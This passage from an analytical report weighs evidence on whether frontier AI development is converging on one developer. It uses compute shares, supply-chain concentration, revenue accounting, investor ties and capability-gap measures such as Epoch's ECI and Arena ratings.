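The formula can't hold for long, because it takes the share past 100% in the sixth year. Well before that, the leading developers would be buying most of what chip makers produce and could grow only as fast as production. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth at that stage would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That seems feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the investment it tracks rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1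 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 50% a year.

Many other users have long contracts for the chips they rent, which could also slow the leaders down. The leaders might also run short of money. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Rubio-Licht (2026) points out in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company's customers mostly pay for what they use and can stop. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

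AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario published in 2025, projects more modest shares of 15–20% each for the two or three largest companies by December 2027, out of a world total of 100 million H100e. A single developer with 30% by then would be well ahead of that forecast, so 30% would be a reasonable threshold to set in advance.

Spending figures for 2026 suggest that Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI. In November, Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing only threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI is probably still ahead, since its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. But Anthropic's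 spending has risen from 42% of OpenAI's in 2025 to roughly 80%. If the two growth rates continue, Anthropic will pass OpenAI in about a year. Both companies may still be pulling away from everyone else.

Spending is a poor substitute for a chip count when prices are changing. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for short-term rentals, which the company's share prospectus says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Google began renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX in October 2026 for $920 million a month. If they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20–1.50 under long contracts in 2025. A developer that went from Meta's rate to Google's might triple its spending without getting more computing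 power.

Chip counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier. Until Epoch AI publishes comparable estimates for the end of 2026, the December 2025 shares are the best available, but they may already be badly wrong.

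### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, the parent of its direct competitor SpaceXAI. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres, and part of the other, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total over the full term at nearly $45 billion.

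Measured by usage, the lease strengthens Anthropic and weakens SpaceXAI. If it had applied in December 2025, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised the HHI among the five developers from about 2,200 to 2,350. Ownership figures would not have changed. Neither measure reflects SpaceX's ability to take the chips back in three months.

The notice period is short compared with the time Anthropic would need to replace the SpaceX chips. By October the companies had expanded the arrangement to two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest date for giving notice is January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic has contracts for much other capacity, but about $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or include a right to terminate. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic expects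 to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose the SpaceX chips before much of this capacity arrives.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that his company had asked for the short notice period (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). But SpaceX has come to depend on the lease as well, and Anthropic can end it on the same terms. Anthropic is reportedly the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026). Evicting Anthropic would be costly, because SpaceX would have to find another tenant quickly or lose a third of its income. SpaceX might still do it, particularly if it came to think that its own laboratory could win with the extra chips.

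Anthropic's other suppliers of computing power are also its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and might learn about its plans from what it rents. Anthropic has built software that can move work between four makes of chip, so that losing one supplier would not stop everything. It is also planning dedicated data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct, but it will lease these too. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

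The number of suppliers can overstate a developer's independence. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business, $31 billion to Microsoft, up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and more than $160 billion for Broadcom's TPUs. No supplier accounts for a majority of the total, but Google designs the TPUs, so the two largest commitments both depend on Google to some degree.

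It is therefore also worth recording how much of each developer's computing power a competitor could withdraw, and how soon, since figures for ownership and use don't show this. Suppose a developer uses 2 million H100e and rents 600,000 of them from a rival on 90 days' notice. Its usage share should appear both with and without those 600,000. If the share without computing power that competitors could withdraw shrinks every year for all developers but one, that is evidence of convergence even if the published shares are stable.

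### Chips, memory and lithography

Data centre owners depend on suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for several steps in the supply chain and found that concentration is generally higher at steps closer to the machines and materials needed to make chips.

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Top three: 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron: all of it | 4,174 |
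| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML: 100% | About 10,000 |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of named firms, so the packaging figure is just 90² and the true figure is slightly higher. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing power and includes cloud services unrelated to AI.

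For AI chips, Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% but gives no HHI. Epoch AI's counts suggest that Nvidia, the largest maker, has a smaller lead in computing power. By the end of 2025, it had sold just over 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, or about 65%. The figures may differ because the first may be a share of one year's chip revenue, while the second is a share of all the computing power sold to date. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Nvidia, so a problem at Nvidia would affect both.

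A supplier with no competitors can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu argues that refusal is the greater danger when an input makes up little of a product's cost. Doubling the price of a material that accounts for 0.1% of what a chip costs to make adds about 0.1% to the total, but nobody can make the chip without the material. Akimitsu's example is gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

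A developer that loses access to new chips can still use its old ones, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks quickly as the total grows. If a developer with 15% of the total could buy no chips for a year while the total tripled, its share would fall to 5%.

High concentration in lithography and packaging is weak evidence that AI itself is converging. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines while at least five large developers compete, and it could just as easily be the only maker if one developer had won. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Data on who gets supplied would help to distinguish the two outcomes.

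A bottleneck in computing power could help one developer win. Economists call it foreclosure when a company that controls an essential input denies it to competitors further down the supply chain. Google could try this, because it designs its own chips, rents them out and runs a frontier laboratory. A shortage could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because the developer with the most money can outbid the others and tie up supply for years. Epoch AI's analysts estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

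But a supplier with only one customer has little bargaining power. If a single developer bought nearly all of Nvidia's output, it could demand a lower price, and Nvidia would have no other large buyer to turn to. TSMC and ASML have the same reason to want several healthy buyers, and they have no frontier laboratory of their own to favour. Suppliers that do have their own laboratory have still mostly chosen to sell to rivals. Google has agreed to provide computing power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX has rented chips to Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer called Reflection AI. So far, commercial incentives seem to favour keeping several customers in business. These deals are weaker evidence of what suppliers would do if they believed that one developer was about to gain a permanent advantage, or if a government told them whom to supply.

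Governments may matter more than the companies here. The bottlenecks are in different countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and China dominates gallium production. Several states can therefore damage the others' AI industries, but none can build the most advanced chips alone. As long as this remains true, it favours a multipolar outcome. One government gaining the power to decide who receives lithography machines, advanced packaging and memory would be much stronger evidence of convergence than a further rise in any one supplier's market share.

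## Measuring revenue, usage and ties between companies

A developer with plenty of computing power may still have few customers. Revenue and usage figures show how customers divide their money and work between developers. If AI were converging on one company through the market, that company's share of both would grow year after year. In 2026 the figures were inconsistent on how concentrated the market was, and even on which company was ahead, because they counted different things.

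### Four ways to count customers' choices

Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay for and gives a developer money for more chips and researchers. It leaves out free use, so a company that gave its model away could have a share of revenue close to zero even if half the world relied on the model.

Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, captures free and cheap use as well. But tokens differ in price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected the prices of 318 models in March 2026 and found that a million input tokens cost anywhere from $0.01 to $150. Token counts also give too much weight to long-winded models, because a model that writes ten pages of reasoning before answering uses far more tokens than one that answers directly, even if both do the same job.

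Customer counts don't show how much each customer pays, so a student and a bank count the same. OpenAI announced in December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Anthropic counts the customers who pay it more than $100,000 a year, and had 11,900 of them according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Together those customers must pay at least $1.19 billion a year, but they could pay many times that. The two companies' counts also overlap, because many people and firms buy from several developers.

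The share of first-time customers who choose a developer can change long before its revenue does. A developer with 70% of existing customers but only 30% of new ones still looks dominant, but it will lose its lead if that continues. This share doesn't show how much new customers go on to spend or whether existing customers switch. Spending on a new model is a similar early signal. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took 5.9% of spending through APIs (the connections that let customers' own software use a model). GPT-6 had taken 23.9% at the same stage. These percentages describe two product launches, so they are a warning about OpenAI's sales but don't measure its market share.

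### A falling index with uncertain shares

Du also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for inference, the business of running trained models for customers. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is like going from a market of 2.2 equal-sized firms to one of 4.8. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the top four firms fell from about 95% to 81%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from no share to 13% within 18 months. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against convergence on one company.

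The market shares are the weak point in Du's HHI. Calculating an HHI requires each firm's sales, but Du's data contain only prices, training costs and technical details. Du therefore estimated the shares from a proxy for sales, but does not describe the proxy.

Whatever the proxy was, the results can't be shares of revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. Every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese ones, was below $1 billion at last count. DeepSeek's share of revenue was therefore about 3% at most, not 13%. Du's trend may still be roughly right, since OpenAI clearly lost the near-monopoly it had in early 2023. By revenue, though, Anthropic gained the most from this.

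Du labels the market of early 2026 "moderately concentrated", using the old cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. The current US threshold is 1,800, so both the HHI of 2,086 and Du's figure of 2,290 for early 2025 indicate a highly concentrated market.

### How usage can spread while revenue concentrates

Akimitsu calculated a much lower HHI from usage on OpenRouter, a platform that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the usage and every other provider had less than 16%. The HHI was at least 1,149, which is close to the value for nine firms with equal shares.

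OpenRouter is also most useful to people who want to switch easily between models. A bank that relies on one developer would probably buy from that developer or through a cloud company, so OpenRouter's figures probably make the market look less concentrated than it is.

Chinese developers had about 66% of the usage on OpenRouter that month and American developers about 33%. But Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Part of this contrast may come from the two figures covering different customers. The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* also reports that Chinese developers earn mainly from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing rather than from subscriptions and APIs.

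Prices probably explain much of the rest. The asset manager Evli says the market has split in two. Makers of cheap models compete so hard that they earn no real profit, while customers keep the most advanced models for the hardest or most delicate tasks. Evli calls the market for these advanced models a duopoly that is profitable if training costs are excluded.

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose ten developers each process 10% of all tokens, so the HHI for usage is 1,000. Two of them charge $10 per million tokens and the other eight charge $0.25. For every million tokens that each developer processes, the revenue is:

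2 × $10 + 8 × $0.25 = $22

Each expensive developer gets 45.5% of the revenue and each cheap one gets 1.1%. The HHI for revenue is about 4,140, equivalent to a market of 2.4 equal firms, even though the same customers' usage on the same day is split equally among ten.

Revenue is the better guide to whether one developer could outspend its rivals on chips. Usage is more informative about whether customers could manage without the leader, because when someone uses a cheaper model for a task, they have usually found it good enough. Usage may be a poor guide for the hardest tasks, which could matter most for research and military power.

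Grouping the same usage by country gives shares of 66% and 33% and an HHI of about 5,400, equivalent to fewer than two equal blocs. This would be the more relevant figure if each government could command all the developers on its territory. Model releases are also more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu finds that in 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in one sample and American organisations released 68, while the HHI by developer was only about 490. Release counts are the weakest of these measures because they give a minor update as much weight as a model that millions of people use.

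### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

Most published revenue figures for AI developers are annualized. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its recent pace. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion.

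The $20 billion difference came from how OpenAI counted sales through partners, such as cloud companies that resell its models, not from lost sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so it records $100 of revenue and lists the $30 as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, so it would record only its own share, $70. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. According to Mills's sources, the $70 billion figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

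Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. 钛媒体 reports that this was $10 billion more than on September 30, which puts the September figure at about $71 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* confirms that OpenAI's lower figure, nearly $50 billion, was also for September. The two companies were about level on gross revenue, at $71 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI, although their headline figures suggest that Anthropic was 42% larger.

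A net comparison is harder because it requires Anthropic's revenue after the cloud companies' cut. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share held in September, about $34 billion of the $71 billion came through them. Anthropic's net revenue would equal OpenAI's $50 billion only if the cloud companies kept $21 billion of this, or about 62%, which is about twice the 30% that Apple usually charges on its App Store. So Anthropic was probably ahead of OpenAI on net revenue and level on gross revenue. Gross revenue is closer to what customers spend on each developer's models, and net revenue is closer to what the developer has left to spend. A forecaster can use either measure, as long as it is the same for both companies.

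Run rates can also overstate annual revenue by projecting one good month over a full year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Its revenue for the first nine months was therefore $33.1 billion, less than half its run rate at the end of that period. OpenAI's run rate is partly a forecast, because it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

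OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If its gross figure was also unchanged, Anthropic's $81 billion was about 16% higher. Comparing the two companies' headline figures, which are calculated differently, gives a lead of 62%.

### When the leader changes

The revenue lead changed hands in 2026, whereas convergence on one company predicts that the same firm stays in front. According to You and Bye, Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion at the start of the year, which left about $21 billion of the combined total for OpenAI. By August, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion and OpenAI just over $40 billion. The HHI for these two companies alone barely reflects the change, falling from 5,800 to about 5,300, because Anthropic now had the large share that OpenAI had held. The accounting difference exaggerates the reversal, and on gross revenue Anthropic may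 not have caught up with OpenAI until September.

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a series of reversals. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the fall of 2025. Google's Gemini models then outperformed OpenAI's, and Google took some of OpenAI's consumer business. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, thanks to a popular coding tool. OpenAI responded in April with GPT-5.5, which quickly ranked among the best models. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters and then stalled.

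This history mixes several kinds of leadership. Google led in model quality and among consumers, while Anthropic led in sales. A forecaster counting changes of leader should choose one measure and require the new leader to stay ahead for some minimum time, such as two quarters, so that a popular release alone doesn't count as a change.

Economists call a market contestable when rivals can realistically take the leader's customers, even if the leader currently has a large share. Several executives told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also began offering more of OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. OpenAI, under pressure from weak sales, withdrew a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a maker of coding software, which suggests that a supplier that needs revenue has less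 power to cut customers off.

A change of leader can also be the start of convergence. Google overtook the early search engines and then kept its lead for two decades. Under convergence, such changes should become rare and then stop. As another illustration, suppose a forecaster thinks the leader in annual revenue has a 60% chance of changing again within two years under stable multipolarity and a 30% chance under convergence. If the leader changes, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5, and a forecaster who began at even odds should lower the probability of convergence to 33%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.40, or 1.75, and the probability rises to 64%.

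The competition has also been limited to three companies, which have changed rank while none of the smaller dedicated developers has come close to them in revenue. This is consistent with several powers persisting, but only two failures or takeovers among the three would leave one.

### Ties that market shares do not show

Two companies can keep their separate market shares after one has gained power over the other. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose its main agreements before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the stakes Amazon and Google would hold after the sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with 14.7% unless the two figures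 count shares differently.

These stakes do not give Amazon or Google control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint a majority of the board.

A stake can still weaken competition. Suppose Google, which sells its own models, takes a customer from Anthropic who is worth $100 of profit to either company. Google gains $100 but loses $13.70 through its 13.7% stake in Anthropic's profits, for a net gain of $86.30. With a 50% stake it would net $50, and if it owned all of Anthropic it would net nothing. Usage statistics would show the same switch between two competitors at every level of ownership. The effect is small at 13.7%, and a rise over several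 years would matter more than the present level.

Conditional funding may give an investor more influence than shares do. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic also sells through its investors. Cloud marketplaces provided 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in early 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all resell its models, also build their own. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, both Anthropic's sales and its access to capital would suffer. The share of each developer's revenue that passes through a competitor is therefore a useful indicator, alongside the leases of computing power that a competitor could end. But the cloud companies compete with one another for these sales, so customers could probably get Anthropic's models elsewhere if one of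 the three stopped offering them.

Some investors have stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Documents that Cen and colleagues collected show that Microsoft has also invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Nvidia was negotiating to invest in OpenAI in February 2026, with reported amounts ranging from about $20 billion to $100 billion. An investor in both companies gains little when one takes business from the other, which could weaken competition, but also has a reason to keep both in business. One such investor told Axios that a single dominant laboratory would be the bigger worry.

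Acquisitions can affect developers' independence without changing their market shares. The HHI rises if one developer buys another, because their shares merge, but not if a developer buys into a supplier that its rivals also use. In 2025, for example, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Cen and colleagues' records show Scale AI doing this work for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Meta. Long commitments can also limit independence. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is no longer exclusive, but it reportedly gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, so OpenAI could not easily withhold an advance from Microsoft before then.

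Cen and colleagues also tried to measure the whole network of ties and concluded that its concentration is rising, but their figures are mixed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 when one company has them all, has risen. The effective number of companies has also risen, which means that the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small firms join. Suppose two companies have 50 ties each, so the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 5,000. If they later have 40 each and twenty newcomers have one each, the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.71 because the companies are now so unequal, while the HHI falls to 3,220 because the two largest have a smaller share of the total.

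The fall in the HHI is the more relevant of the two figures for convergence toward one agent, since having many tiny firms doesn't bring the leaders any closer to merging. But neither figure is strong evidence. The network counts a company's ties and ignores their size, so a multibillion-dollar investment can count the same as a minor software partnership.

The network also contains clusters of companies that share many of the same partners. OpenAI is in one with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, Anthropic is in another with Amazon, and Google is in a third. These clusters look like separate blocs, but the method puts each company into only one, so it separates Google from Anthropic despite Google's stake in Anthropic and its $30 billion of conditional funding.

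### If competitors agreed to slow down

Competitors could also give up some independence by agreeing to act together. If the heads of four leading American developers all publicly called for slower AI development, their statements alone would be weak evidence of a secret agreement. Executives who each worried about the same risks would say similar things whether or not they had agreed on anything.

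Private messages setting a common schedule would be much stronger evidence. So would finished models that all four companies held back at the same time, or a penalty for a company that broke the agreement. A new model from one of the four would show that that company had not stopped, but it wouldn't rule out an agreement to go more slowly.

Even a proven agreement among the four companies would fall well short of a singleton, because they would also need a way to stop members that left and developers that had never joined. If they couldn't stop outside developers, a slowdown among four American companies would mainly give Chinese developers time to catch up.

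## Measuring the gap between the leading developer and its rivals

A lead in model capability that grew every year would be evidence of convergence, because better models help a developer win customers, raise money and do its own research. Sales and chip counts don't measure how good a developer's models are.

### How ECI puts models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI models. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

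Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The score a model should get is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. If one model scores 50% on both, a model five ECI points better should score about 60% on WeirdML and 74% on ARC-AGI.

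A computer estimates all these values together from the scores, so a benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. A model doesn't have to have a score on every benchmark, but it needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. The differences between scores also depend on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

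Each score is the middle of a range of plausible values. Epoch AI reports a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's true position relative to the two fixed models, if the formula is right. The interval doesn't account for errors in the formula or for developers tuning their models to the tests.

The uncertainty interval around a model's score can be wider than its lead over the next model. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. These scores are almost no evidence that either model was better. In June, ProPakistani had reported the opposite order, with Fable 5 on 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 160. The order changed because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive.

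Two models with overlapping intervals aren't always tied, because some errors raise or lower both scores together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's current method allows direct comparisons between models. The probability that one model is better than another is more useful here than two separate intervals.

### Points, months and time in first place

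A lead in points is the difference between two developers' scores on the same day. A lag in months is the time between one developer reaching a level and another reaching it. Time in first place is how long the leader keeps the top score. A developer could stay first for two years by a single point, or lead by fifteen points and be overtaken within weeks.

GPT-4 held first place the longest, for 352 days from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counts 17 further leading models up to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days, although GPT-5.5 Pro was still leading when the data ended. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of these leads ended because of differences too small to be meaningful.

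These figures treat each model separately, and OpenAI's models often replaced other OpenAI models in first place. Its o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 led for 98, so OpenAI was first for 194 days in a row. The dates and scores in Epoch AI's table imply two more long runs, of about seven months from April 2025 and about six months from December 2025. First place therefore passed from one company to another much less often than the seven-week median suggests. OpenAI's margin was usually small, though. On February 5, 2026, for example, its new GPT-5.3 Codex was only 0.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day.

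The same table can be used to calculate lags. For each model below, the lag is the time since another company's model first reached at least the same score.

| Developer and model | Release date | ECI | First to reach that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5, 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | 7 weeks |
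| Meta, Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6 months |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | April 17, 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025, or an earlier model | At least 8 months |

The intervals are wide enough that the shortest lags could easily be zero. All the models in the table are closed, and open-weight models need a separate measurement. Alibaba is Chinese and the other developers are American. On this evidence, at least three developers in at least two countries were within twelve months of the best public model in mid-2026, which meets one condition of the stable multipolarity hypothesis set out earlier.

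### A four-month lead that lasted a week

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the five-point lead was worth:

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) names them as the top two models on ECI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

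Four months is how long the industry would normally take to raise the record from 169 to 174. It doesn't estimate how long OpenAI would need from November 9, because OpenAI kept working after releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished by the time Fable 5.2 came out, and the observed lag between the two companies was about a week.

Release dates explain part of the five-point gap. GPT-6 Astra was two months older than Fable 5.2, and normal progress adds about 2.3 points in two months. If two equally good developers each improved by 14 points a year and released a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months, the one that released last would always lead by about 2.3 points. The lead would change hands every two months. Comparing average scores over a full release cycle would remove this effect.

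Staggered releases also affect the lags in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two weeks behind when it came out. It was still Google's highest-scoring model on June 9, four months after other companies had reached its level, though Google may have been making steady progress all that time.

The conversion into months also depends on which trend the forecaster uses. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 11.4 points in 197 days, or about 21 points a year. At that pace, five points is less than three months. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the industry trend hides separate changes at each company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's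 recent pace may be a delayed version of OpenAI's earlier speedup, and projecting it forward as a growing lead would be a mistake. Tracking each developer's own trend also helps to answer the separate question of whether a lead can compound.

Comparing scores from different dates can also exaggerate a lead. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. Subtracting the old score from Fable 5.2's 174 would give a lead of eight points, or almost seven months, instead of five points. Lee found that the leader depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167.

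GPT-6 Astra was first for about nine weeks, slightly longer than the median. Its successor and Fable 5.2 are now too close to rank. A forecaster who counts time in first place should therefore set a minimum margin, such as three points, and record smaller differences as ties.

### What human votes measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different instrument, the Arena leaderboard. On Arena, people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The results produce ratings like those of chess players, in which a gap of d points implies that the higher-rated model wins this share of the votes:

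1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, SpaceXAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. At the 22-point gap between first and fourth, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. A year earlier that gap was about 97 points, so voters would have preferred the first-place model to the fourth about 64% of the time. In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough for voters to prefer its model about 76% of the time. Like the shorter leads on ECI, this narrowing is evidence against convergence on one developer.

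However, the two instruments rank the developers differently. OpenAI was fourth on Arena in March 2026 but first on ECI. SpaceXAI was second on Arena, yet the model it released in April was at least eight months behind on ECI.

Arena votes measure which answer people prefer. Few voters can check a difficult proof or read a large program, and most everyday requests are easy enough for several models to handle well. The ratings can therefore be close even if one model can do much harder work than the rest. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can improve their ranking by testing private versions of a model and training on Arena data.

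Results differed on a harder test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and the best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Many people on Twitter preferred another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 10.1%. Kan and colleagues think those opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, because few of the people posting have problems hard enough to show differences between the best models.

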